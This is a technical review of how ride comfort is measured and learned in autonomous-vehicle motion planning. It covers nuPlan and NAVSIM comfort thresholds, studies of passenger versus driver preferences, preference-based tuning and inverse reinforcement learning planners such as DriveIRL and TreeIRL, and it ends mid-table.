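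For faster driving, Bae and colleagues relied on studies of human drivers. The highest acceleration in the driving tests was 3.07 m/s². Other studies found lateral accelerations of up to about 4 m/s² and recommended limits for a typical driver of 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) laterally and 0.2 g (2.0 m/s²) longitudinally. Jerk typically stayed below 2 m/s³ except in emergency braking.

The aggressive profile uses none of these figures. Each of its values is below the highest that the cited drivers produced, but Bae and colleagues give no rule for deriving its values from theirs. Oddly, the "normal" profile allows less braking than the cautious one. These profiles are better understood as engineers' choices informed by human data than as limits learned from it. This matters because other researchers have since enforced limits from this compilation as hard rules.

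In simulation, the same route took 274 seconds with the cautious profile and 145 seconds with the aggressive one. With both profiles, the car sometimes went outside the acceleration limits, mainly because its speed lagged behind the plan, as in the road test. Its accelerations were within the limits in 88.3 per cent of samples with the cautious profile and 81.4 per cent with the aggressive one.

### nuPlan's pass-or-fail test

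Benchmarks check whether a planner's motion in simulation stays within limits taken from human drivers. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark from Motional, contains about 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Planners drive through simulated scenarios of up to 15 seconds, and the comfort test checks seven quantities. Two of them concern yaw, the turning of the car's heading.

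| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Combined jerk in both directions | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

The developers set these values by examining expert trajectories. They don't specify a percentile or a filter in their description of the test, so anyone who reuses the thresholds also needs the smoothing from nuPlan's code. For example, the abrupt stop at the red light fails the test on its raw jerk of 20 m/s³ but passes easily when the jerk is averaged over one second.

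The limits are loose by any standard based on passengers, because they mark the edge of what drivers normally do, and that includes plenty of uncomfortable motion. A car travelling at 50 km/h can go from coasting to a deceleration of 4 m/s² within one second and stay within the limits. The hardest peak anyone felt in the Delft experiment was 2 m/s², and backward pulses just above that are "Terrible" on the experiment's scale. The acceleration and jerk limits also exceed every corresponding value in Bae and colleagues' aggressive profile.

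nuPlan moves its simulated cars with the kinematic bicycle model, which stops being valid on dry asphalt at a lateral acceleration of 4.9 m/s². The lateral limit is 4.89 m/s², so a planner fails the lateral test only at about the point where the simulated motion becomes unreliable. The yaw-rate limit of 0.95 rad/s matters only below about 5 m/s. Lateral acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so a faster car reaches the lateral limit first.

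A planner scores 1 if all seven quantities stay within their limits throughout the scenario, and 0 otherwise. It therefore gets the same 0 for slightly exceeding one limit for a tenth of a second as for exceeding all of them by a wide margin. Within the limits, braking at 1 m/s² scores the same as braking at 4 m/s².

Comfort also counts for little in nuPlan's closed-loop score. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, lists the weights as 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. The benchmark then multiplies the weighted average by scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making at least minimal progress.

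In 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested their planner PDM-Hybrid on 1,118 scenarios. It scored 95 out of 100 for comfort, while replayed human drives scored 99. The human score suggests that recorded human driving stays within all seven thresholds in about 99% of scenarios. A perfect comfort score would have raised PDM-Hybrid's total by at most 0.6 points out of 100. A developer seeking a higher ranking had more to gain from improving the progress score, which was 90 to 92.

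The planner also uses the comfort test to choose how to drive. Its rule-based core, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining three positions across the lane with five target speeds. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them with a close copy of nuPlan's metrics, including comfort, and selects the best. The thresholds, which were first used to describe human drivers, therefore act as a soft constraint in the planner, with the penalty for breaking them set by the benchmark's weight for comfort.

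### Comfort in the NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, gives planners real camera and lidar recordings and asks for a four-second trajectory. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, its score takes its name from the PDM planner, which used the same scoring function to choose among its candidates. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the score as

score = collision mark × road mark × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

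Every mark is between 0 and 1. If the car causes a collision or leaves the road, the corresponding mark reduces or cancels the whole score. Progress is measured as a fraction of what a safe reference planner could achieve. Time to collision and comfort are pass or fail, and comfort uses nuPlan's thresholds.

Suppose a car avoids collisions, stays on the road, passes the time-to-collision test and makes 90 per cent of the possible progress. It scores 95.8 out of 100 if it passes the comfort test and 79.2 if it fails. In a scene without other violations, failing the comfort test lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. The penalty is noticeable, but planners hardly ever fail the test.

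The human drivers in the NAVSIM data scored 99.9 for comfort. A baseline that drives straight ahead at constant speed, regardless of obstacles, scored 100. The same baseline had an overall score of 22.4 on scenes that Dauner and colleagues selected for requiring a decision. It collided with things and left the road without exceeding any comfort threshold before impact.

Their selection of scenes probably made the comfort test even easier to pass. To remove faulty recordings, they dropped every scene in which the human driver scored below 80. A driver who failed only the comfort test could score at most 83, and would score below 80 if progress was under 92 per cent. Before this selection, human progress averaged 84.7 per cent. The selection would therefore have removed many of the rare scenes with rough human driving, including any hard stops for real hazards.

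### Near-perfect scores

Later planners have also scored at or near the maximum for comfort. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 planners on NAVSIM's standard test set, most of them published in 2025 or 2026. For comfort, 11 scored 100, 6 scored 99.9, and the other two scored 99.3 and 96.7. Total scores ranged from 81.7 to 93.6.

UniAD, a planner from 2023, and CodeWAM, published in November 2026, both scored 100 for comfort. Their total scores were 83.4 and 93.6, so the whole improvement came from other parts of the score. Comfort now adds nearly the same amount to almost every entry's total. Even the planner that scored 96.7 for comfort lost only about half a point from its total.

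A score of 100 means that a planner's four-second trajectories rarely, if ever, go beyond what human drivers normally do. That would help catch a badly broken planner, but it does not distinguish a planner that glides up to a red light from one that brakes at 4 m/s² every time. It also can't show whether passengers would prefer one planner to another, and four seconds is too short for motion sickness to build up.

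NAVSIM's simulation also misses discomfort caused by replanning. It keeps the first trajectory fixed for all four seconds, whereas a real car replans several times a second. If successive plans are inconsistent, the car may brake, release the brake and brake again, even though each plan is smooth on its own.

### Comparing successive plans

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM with two comfort tests. Each test has a weight of 2, while progress and time to collision have weights of 5 each and lane keeping has a weight of 2. Comfort makes up a quarter of the weighted average, up from a sixth in the first version.

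History comfort places 1.5 seconds of recorded human motion before the planned trajectory and applies nuPlan's thresholds to the whole sequence. This catches plans that are smooth on their own but do not fit the car's existing motion. In an example from Cao and colleagues' supplementary material, almost everything stays within bounds, but yaw acceleration exceeds its limit just where the planner takes over from the human.

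Extended comfort compares two successive plans over the period that both cover. For acceleration, it computes the root-mean-square difference

√( (1/T) Σ (a_new − a_old)² ),

where T is the number of time steps in the overlap. It does the same for jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. The planner passes if the differences are no more than 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration.

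Suppose one plan brakes at a steady 1 m/s², and the plan made half a second later brakes at 2 m/s². Both are well within nuPlan's limits, but they differ by 1 m/s² throughout, so the planner fails. If it kept switching between the two, passengers would feel their heads nod every half second, which no test that looks at one plan at a time would detect.

But extended comfort also penalises changes that nobody feels. In the gentle red-light stop, braking builds up to 2 m/s² over one second. If one plan starts braking now and the next postpones the same stop by half a second, then over a 3.5-second overlap the plans differ by about 0.5 m/s² in acceleration, which passes, but by about 1.1 m/s³ in jerk, which is more than twice the limit. The planner fails even though the car has not started braking and the eventual stop is just as smooth.

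A planner can also fail the test when its new plan should differ sharply from the old one, for example because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. A planner that consistently plans to brake harshly passes, because the test measures consistency between plans, which contributes to comfort but is not the same thing. Cao and colleagues took the test's definition from the paper on an earlier planner, Hydra-MDP++, and present the thresholds as predefined values without saying what measurements they are based on.

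### The human filter

The new version also forgives some failures. If the human driver failed a test in the same scene, the planner receives full marks for that test:

filtered mark = 1 if the human's mark is 0; otherwise the planner's own mark.

Cao and colleagues added this filter because labels can be wrong and good driving can break simple rules. In one example, a truck hid a green traffic light that the dataset recorded as red, so the human driver seemed to have run a red light. In another, the driver passed close to a stationary car in a narrow turn, which is normal there but fails the time-to-collision test.

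The filter also discards useful information about comfort. If a van pulls out and the human driver brakes at 4.2 m/s², just over the limit, the human fails history comfort, so every planner passes it in that scene, even one that brakes at 8 m/s². A planner that jerks the steering wheel also passes, because the filter applies to the whole test, not just the threshold the human exceeded. History comfort therefore gives no information in the scenes where people drove hardest, which are the ones that could show how a planner trades comfort against safety.

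Without the filter, however, a planner would lose points for braking as hard as a human had to. A narrower rule could waive the penalty only for the quantity whose limit the human exceeded, and only up to the human's value. In the example, a planner could then brake at up to 4.2 m/s² without penalty, but not at 8 m/s².

Autoware's developers have adapted the scoring for their own software, and Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* exempts extended comfort from the filter because that metric compares consecutive plans by the same planner. A recording holds only the path the human drove. Any two pieces of that path are identical where they overlap, so the human would always pass.

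### Scores under the new rules

CodeWAM scored 92.1 on the standard test set under the second version's rules and 50.6 on the harder set, navhard. In navhard, planners respond first to 450 real scenes, then to 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car is somewhat off the human's path. The benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages, so a planner that did fairly well on both, with 71 out of 100 on each, would still total only about 50.

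In the synthetic scenes, Cao and colleagues use a similar trajectory from a human driving dataset as the car's history before the plan. History comfort therefore tests whether a planner can take over smoothly from a person, even in the second stage. A planner never has to continue from an awkward state that its own rough driving would have caused.

Total scores from before and after autumn 2025 are hard to compare. On 29 September 2025 the developers corrected an error in how the human filter affected the total score, according to the NAVSIM changelog copied on Gitpedia. *DriveFuture* (2026), which presents another planner, marks scores from the earlier calculation with an asterisk. A gap of a few points between an early 2025 planner and a 2026 planner may partly reflect the correction.

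There is also little evidence that the new comfort tests predict how a car would behave when it keeps replanning. Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage scores with closed-loop results in nuPlan for 83 planners. The scores explained 80 per cent of the variation, against 70 per cent for the best single-stage method. This agreement supports the benchmark as a whole, but the comparison had to leave out extended comfort, the benchmark's most distinctive comfort test, because nuPlan does not support it in closed-loop simulation.

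Developers have begun to build planners around these tests. CodeWAM simulates how the car would carry out each candidate plan, then compares the resulting acceleration, jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration with those of the previous plan, using the same kind of root-mean-square difference as extended comfort. It also checks how smoothly each candidate continues the car's recorded motion, much like history comfort. It combines these measures with predicted safety and progress in a formula modelled on the benchmark's score. This may well make the ride steadier, but a high comfort score is weaker evidence of a steady ride when the planner has used the test to choose its plans.

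## Drivers' habits and passengers' wishes

A limit taken from recorded driving suits passengers only if they like how drivers drive. Passengers may not, because drivers decide when the car brakes or turns, so they can brace or lean in advance, and they have a steering wheel to hold. A passenger who is reading has neither advantage. Horn and colleagues cite research in which passengers who looked away from the road tilted their heads less consistently and were more susceptible to the sideways force in bends.

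Drivers also choose the pace, and they accept discomfort to save time. Braking from 50 km/h to a stop at 1.5 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds longer than covering the same distance at a steady 50 km/h. At 3 m/s², the difference is 2.3 seconds. A driver who is late may brake at 3 m/s² for every red light to save about two seconds each time. The recording includes the hard braking but not what the driver thought of it, and a passenger who is using a laptop and has no appointment might prefer a gentler stop, even if it takes two seconds longer.

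### 2.85 against 2.12 m/s²

Two figures from the preceding sections seem to confirm the mismatch. The 99th-percentile acceleration in Feng and colleagues' recordings of everyday driving is 2.85 m/s², a third higher than the 2.12 m/s² above which the typical Delft participant called a forward pulse "Terrible".

Two problems weaken this comparison. The higher figure marks the start of the hardest 1 per cent of ordinary driving, which drivers themselves may well dislike. The lower figure is an extrapolation, because the strongest pulse tested in Delft peaked at 2 m/s² and de Winkel and colleagues let participants place "Terrible" beyond anything they had felt.

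The simulator may also have made each pulse feel worse than the same acceleration on a road. Participants heard a beep before each pulse but did not know its direction or strength. Their closed eyes probably explain little of the gap, since looking at a phone did not reduce comfort in Horn and colleagues' automated Golf, and even made the braking feel weaker. But that test involved only gentle braking, so closed eyes might still reduce comfort at 2 m/s².

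Unpredictability probably matters more. In Carlowitz and colleagues' study, passengers could see why the car was braking, and they accepted braking rates above the "Terrible" threshold. When a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly, they also accepted rates above the drivers' 99th percentile. None of these experiments varied predictability alone, so we don't know how much of the gap it explains, but it could explain all of it. A fairer test has the same people both drive and ride as passengers.

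### Riding with one's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24, as both drivers and passengers. The students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date, they rode through some of the same situations as passengers, each in four styles: their own recorded driving, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had prepared by demonstration.

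The students did not know that one of the drives was their own. Basu and colleagues disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out some of the wobble in the steering. After each ride, the students rated its comfort and safety, how much they would like it for everyday use, and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from quantities such as the gap to the car in front, the distance at which braking began and the speed in turns.

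Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own in at least one situation. Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and the difference was significant in two of the four situations: a lane change with a fast car approaching, and a stop at a traffic light followed by a left turn. In another lane change, several students had left larger gaps than the defensive car did, and on average the students preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, complained that the car left too much room.

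Most of them believed they were choosing their own style. In each situation, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. Preferred style correlated with perceived own style at 0.86, but perceived own style correlated with actual own style at only 0.40. People may therefore say they want a car that drives like them but dislike one that copies their driving accurately.

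Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) write in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* that studies converge on a benefit from copying the driver's own style. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trust self-driving cars want one that drives as they do. Where these findings rely on people's own descriptions of their driving, they may reflect how people imagine they drive.

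Basu and colleagues used a simulator that did not move, and their score contains neither acceleration nor jerk. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about comfort limits, though it is good evidence about gaps and speeds among a few young drivers.

### What later studies found

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) describes a newer experiment that did include motion. Fourteen people drove a simulated motorway in a Golf cabin on a moving platform, then rode in automated mode and adjusted the driving style on a touchscreen. They settled on automated driving that was slower than their own, with less jerk, larger gaps and a more central position in the lane.

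Some of that difference may come from the software, since an automated controller can hold the centre of the lane better than a person whatever style the passenger selects, and may also produce less jerk. Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often the inverse of their own driving, based on mostly negative similarity scores. It is unclear from the description of the method whether they standardised manual and automated drives together. If they did, a general shift towards caution would be enough to make the scores negative, even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest settings. The evidence for a general shift is therefore more convincing than the evidence for an inversion.

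Other studies also found that people often want automation to drive differently from how they drive, in specific respects. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, found that drivers generally want adaptive cruise control to keep a larger gap than they keep themselves. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred their own style.

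The evidence on speed is less clear. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), 20 people chose a comfortable speed of 99 km/h on average when driving and 96 km/h when the car was partially automated. People who chose higher speeds when driving also tended to choose higher speeds under automation (correlation 0.89).

In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 24 people drove a replica of a British road in a moving simulator in Leeds and rated three automated driving styles on the same road. They were more comfortable when the car's speed and longitudinal jerk resembled their own, but less comfortable when its lateral jerk did. The analysis used only the size of each difference, so it cannot show whether they preferred more or less lateral jerk than their own. All the similarities together explained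 only 4 per cent of the variation in comfort.

Passengers do not always prefer gentler braking. Horn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a braking profile derived from manual driving, which peaked at 0.81 m/s². Passengers thought this braking began too early and liked it less than a quicker stop at 1.35 m/s².

These comparisons come mostly from simulators, and evidence from real roads is less direct. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites the same researchers' earlier road study of a predictive cruise control, which automatically slows for bends and speed limits. Drivers overrode it mostly because they wanted a different speed, with no traffic forcing them to act. Those who did so more often were less satisfied.

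### Better demonstrators and corrected demonstrations

One remedy is to record people who drive for the benefit of passengers. Horn and colleagues took two of their braking profiles from a professional chauffeur, who released the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked gently. More passengers chose the softer of these two profiles as their favourite than chose either alternative, although they seemed to prefer a single continuous deceleration for stop signs.

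Another remedy is to let the occupant correct the car while it drives. Schwager and colleagues tested a method that does this for speed:

1. The car drives a familiar route at its planned speeds and records where the driver presses a pedal.
2. The software extends each correction backward by half its length, up to a maximum of three seconds, because people react late.
3. It averages the corrected speeds with its own plan, because people overreact, and smooths the result.
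4. On the next trip, the result becomes the new plan.

Suppose the car slows to 70 km/h, but the driver holds it at 80 km/h for 40 metres. The new plan starts the change 20 metres earlier and sets a target of about 75 km/h. If the driver holds the car at 80 km/h again, the next plan sets a target of 77.5 km/h.

In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance rated their satisfaction with the speeds at 3.06 out of 5 for the ordinary system and 4.14 for the adaptive one. Corrections were in force for 55 per cent of driving time with the ordinary system and 23 per cent with the adaptive one. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The adaptive system also learned from accidental pedal presses, which drivers found hard to undo, and it could learn to exceed the speed limit. The participants had pedals and were watching the road,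 unlike a passenger in the back of a robotaxi.

### Moving the boundary with yes and no

Passenger feedback can also replace demonstrations altogether. Kalabic, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers’ preferred driving styles using g-g plots*, did this at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL). A g-g plot is a chart of longitudinal against lateral acceleration, and the controller had to stay inside a boundary drawn on it:

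|longitudinal / its limit|^p + |lateral / its limit|^p ≤ 1.

Speeding up and braking have separate limits. The exponent p determines how much lateral and longitudinal acceleration the car may combine. With all limits at 3 m/s² and a lateral acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the car may brake at 2.6 m/s² if p is 2, at 1.5 m/s² if p is 1, and at 0.5 m/s² if p is 0.6.

The passenger sat in a motion chair in front of a monitor while the simulated car circled a track. Each part of the track tested one limit: speeding up on a straight, braking, taking a bend at constant speed, or accelerating through a bend. During each manoeuvre the passenger answered a question such as "Did you like the braking?" by pressing a yes button, which raised the limit, or a no button, which lowered it. When the answer differed from the one given for the previous manoeuvre of the same kind, the value just tried became a new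 upper or lower bound. Later changes to the limit became smaller as the bounds moved closer together.

The table shows these rules applied to an imaginary passenger who dislikes braking above 2.9 m/s². The starting range is 0 to 5 m/s², and the largest step is 0.5 m/s².

| Braking limit tried (m/s²) | Answer | Range afterwards (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | yes | 0–5 |
| 2.50 | yes | 0–5 |
| 3.00 | no | 0–3.00 |
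| 2.50 | yes | 2.50–3.00 |
| 3.00 | no | 2.50–3.00 |
| 2.69 | yes | 2.69–3.00 |
| 3.00 | no | 2.69–3.00 |
| 2.81 | yes | 2.81–3.00 |

The exponent followed a simpler rule. It started at 2 and dropped by 0.2 after every no, and it could never rise again.

Two men and one woman took part, and their answers settled within about 10 to 12 minutes. Each ended with a different boundary, which Kalabic and colleagues interpret as evidence of personal preferences. But with one session per person, the differences could also reflect inconsistent answers. Because the bounds never widen, an early answer can permanently restrict the passenger. One participant rejected a lateral limit, later accepted the same value repeatedly, and could not go beyond it.

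The chair is a more serious problem for the measured limits. It could tilt, heave and vibrate but not apply a sustained force, so bends felt unrealistic. One participant judged the acceleration through the bend from the speedometer. The experiment shows that yes-or-no answers can set an explicit limit quickly, but the limits it produced should not be used in a real car.

### Starting from drivers and asking passengers

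Tuning a planner with several settings takes more than a yes or no about each limit, because the settings interact. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) uses preferential Bayesian optimisation, in which the passenger rides with two combinations of settings and says which was better. The planner minimises travel time plus penalties on the squares of five quantities: speeding up, braking, lateral acceleration, and jerk in each direction. The method searches for the five penalty weights the passenger likes best.

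It assumes that each setting has a hidden utility for the passenger, and that

probability of preferring A to B = Φ( (utility of A − utility of B) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ expresses how inconsistent the answers are. If A is better by one σ, the passenger chooses it 76 per cent of the time. After each answer, a statistical model updates its estimate of the utility of every setting, including untried ones. It then picks the next pair so that the better of the two has the highest expected utility.

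Without prior knowledge, the search is slow and includes some awful rides. Theiner and colleagues therefore start it with a virtual passenger built from human driving on a 2.4 km test track. They had 22 laps in five driving styles and used four of the styles to build it. The virtual passenger prefers whichever setting makes the car drive more like the recorded drivers. From 4.8 million possible comparisons, the method keeps the 243 with the clearest winners. It gives these a larger σ than the real passenger's answers, so that the real passenger's answers can override them.

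In simulation, the ordinary method needed about 60 comparisons to find a setting as good as the one the informed method found in its first comparison. At two laps per comparison, that is 288 km of driving. The informed method also tried fewer extreme styles.

However, the "real" passenger in this test was also a computer model, built from the fifth driving style, so the experiment assumed that passengers want to be driven the way some driver drives. The driving data steered the search away from excessive speed, but also from unusually slow cornering. A passenger who wants a more cautious ride than any recorded driver gave might need many more comparisons, and the experiment did not test how many.

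### One limit per person, or one for all

People disagree about comfort, and correcting the car made Schwager and colleagues' participants more satisfied. Both findings support personal limits, but a single number per person may be the wrong form. Schwager and colleagues cite evidence that drivers consistently intervene in certain bends but not in similar ones, so no single personal limit on lateral acceleration would satisfy them everywhere. Passengers' wishes also change from trip to trip. Robotaxi users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) wanted faster driving when in a hurry and smoother driving when with an elderly or pregnant companion.

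Collecting the feedback is also a burden, and reading it from passengers' faces may not work. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) bases its comfort model on vehicle motion and skin conductance instead.

Using the same limit for every rider requires no data about individuals, and engineers only have to test it once. It also provides part of the benefit of personalisation if most people want a car somewhat more cautious than their own driving. But the limit must either suit the most sensitive rider or leave some riders uncomfortable.

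Personal weights in a planner's cost function do not solve that problem. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, learned weights for speed, acceleration and motion sickness from three invented passengers. One of them, Zoey, cared only about speed until her sickness reached 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, and strongly disliked anything beyond that. When she was made highly susceptible to sickness, one of four test rides reached 1.08, because the learned weights let the planner trade a little sickness for speed instead of treating 1 as a limit.

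The two approaches can work together. A common outer limit would protect people who might fall or get hurt, and feedback would adjust the ride within that limit. In a shared car, the strictest limit any passenger needs would then have to apply, even if the others are in a hurry.

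## Learning comfort as a cost by inverse reinforcement learning

Theiner and colleagues need a passenger to compare rides. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) does too, and it learns the same five weights on acceleration and jerk. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers such weights from recorded driving, without asking anyone to compare rides.

The usual cost is a weighted sum:

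cost = w₁ × duration + w₂ × ∫ acceleration² dt + w₃ × ∫ jerk² dt + …

The quantities multiplied by the weights are called features. Engineers choose the features and the algorithm finds the weights. A driver with a high w₃ gives up time for a smoother ride.

### One step of the fitting

The most common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, dates from 2008. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, it makes the probability of a trajectory fall exponentially with its cost:

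probability of a trajectory = exp(−cost) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken. Drivers therefore usually pick cheap trajectories, but not always. Of all the distributions that reproduce the average features in the recordings, this one is the most random, so it assumes the least about the driver.

Fitting adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient for each weight is

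average feature the model expects − average feature in the demonstrations.

If the model expects more squared jerk than the driver produced, jerk is too cheap and its weight goes up.

Suppose a car can stop from 10 m/s in three ways, each with one second to build up the braking and one second to release it. One of these, the gentle stop, is the six-second stop at the red light from the first section. The cost has only two features, duration and squared jerk, to keep the arithmetic short.

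| Stop | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Duration (s) | ∫ jerk² dt (m²/s⁵) | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 11 | 2 | 33% | 53% |
| Gentle | 2 | 6 | 8 | 33% | 38% |
| Hard | 4 | 3.5 | 32 | 33% | 9% |

The driver makes the gentle stop every time. Both weights start at zero, so the model assigns equal probability to all three stops, which gives an average duration of 6.83 seconds and an average squared jerk of 14. The driver's averages are 6 and 8, so the gradient is 0.83 for duration and 6 for squared jerk. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.0083 and 0.06. The cost of the gentle stop is now 0.0083 × 6 + 0.06 × 8 = 0.53, compared with 0.21 for the slow stop and 1.95 for the hard one. These costs give the probabilities in the last column.

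The gentle stop has become more likely, but the probability of the slow stop has risen even more. The model's expected duration is now 8.4 seconds and its expected squared jerk is 7.1, so the next step raises the weight on duration and slightly lowers the weight on jerk.

Because this driver always chooses the gentle stop, the weights would keep growing and the model would become ever more certain of that choice. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) prevents this by subtracting a small penalty on the squared weights. It also uses a finite set of candidates, as in the example, and treats the one closest to the driver's actual motion as the driver's choice.

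Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied the method to personal driving styles in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015). They represented trajectories as continuous curves, which can be differentiated to get acceleration and jerk, and also used features for speed and distance to other vehicles. Because continuous trajectories cannot all be enumerated, they approximated the model's expected feature values with those of the single lowest-cost trajectory. This works well if the driver is close to optimal, but it ignores how much the driver varies. Using data from real drivers, they learned cost functions that reproduced different styles, although this tests only how closely the results resemble the driver's behavior.

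### Several costs for the same driving

In the example, the planner would choose the gentle stop over the other two whenever the weight on duration is between 1.2 and 9.6 times the weight on squared jerk. The recordings alone cannot narrow this range, but the exact ratio matters once the options change. If the planner could also stop at 3 m/s², it would do so at ratios above 6 and choose the gentle stop at ratios below 6.

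*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that infinitely many rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls this ambiguity the main problem of the early method of Abbeel and Ng (2004), which looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms everyone else. The maximum entropy method reduces this ambiguity by also using how often drivers choose each option. But if drivers always choose the same option, the penalty on large weights determines which reward is learned, and that penalty contains no information about the driver.

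Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, learned cost weights from four people who drove a real car around orange cones in whatever way would feel comfortable if the car were driving itself. More than one set of weights typically gave the same path, so Gu and colleagues chose the set with the most even weights. They also fitted limits on lateral acceleration, speeding up and braking to each person's speed. One driver's lateral limit was 3.9 m/s² with one obstacle and 0.89 m/s² with two.

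When Gu and colleagues applied the parameters from the single obstacle to a new layout, the average speed error rose from about 0.2 to 3.4 m/s. They attribute this to the randomness of human driving and recommend collecting more data. More data would help if randomness is the cause, but not if a driver's speed depends on something the model leaves out. The lateral limit also changes fourfold when the cones are moved, so it describes one manoeuvre better than it describes the driver.

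### DriveIRL: learning only the score

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner from Motional that drove on the Las Vegas Strip. It works in three stages:

1. A hand-written generator usually proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with constant accelerations from −5.0 to 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter imagines following each trajectory for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s². It removes the trajectory if the car would come within 1.5 metres of a vehicle ahead that brakes at 3.5 m/s².
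3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the best one.

Only the score is learned. The dataset contained about 556 hours of expert driving, and training treated the candidate nearest to the expert's path as the expert's choice.

The network replaces the weighted sum, but engineers still chose its six kinds of input, which include the highest jerk, the highest lateral acceleration, and the planned motion joined to the previous second of driving. Continuity with past motion mattered much more than the highest jerk. Removing the link to past motion lowered the comfort score in simulation from 0.840 to 0.697, while removing the highest jerk lowered it only to 0.825. None of the inputs adds up motion over a long ride, so even with more driving data the network could not learn a limit on the dose that causes motion sickness.

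On 3,000 test scenarios, DriveIRL was less comfortable than the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple hand-written formula for following other cars. The comfort test uses the same thresholds as nuPlan, which Phan-Minh and colleagues had also adjusted to what worked on the Strip.

| Driver | Comfort score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.984 | 0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.898 | 0.005 |
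| DriveIRL without filter | 0.830 | 0.003 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.815 | 0.001 |

The simulation moved the car exactly along each plan, which sometimes exaggerated jerk. The generator's candidates were also less comfortable than the human paths. In a separate test on six-second scenarios, the human paths scored 0.962 for comfort, the candidates nearest to them 0.880, and the network's choices 0.851. About three quarters of the gap between the network and the human therefore came from the available candidates.

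On the Strip, DriveIRL without the filter drove 8.8 of 11 miles autonomously, and the safety driver took over twice because of its behaviour. With the filter it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where this was mandatory. These drives showed that the planner could handle dense traffic, but they were far too short to establish how comfortable its driving was.

### Better candidates, and what the score adds

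Motional later replaced the generator with a tree search in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The search tries out sequences of speeding up and slowing down against predicted traffic, then passes 100 promising trajectories to a scoring network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving. The team also tested the search alone, with the car following the search's first choice. Comparing this with the full system shows what the learned score contributes.

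The table gives the average number of miles between events on public roads in Las Vegas, so higher is better.

| | Search alone | TreeIRL | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total miles | 115.8 | 268.4 | 64.3 | 87.9 |
| Discomfort, noted by the test team | 1.40 | 2.42 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| Jerky driving, noted by the test team | 2.83 | 13.42 | 6.43 | 2.20 |
| Brake taps, measured | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
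| Safety takeovers | 7.68 | 17.89 | 1.43 | 6.76 |

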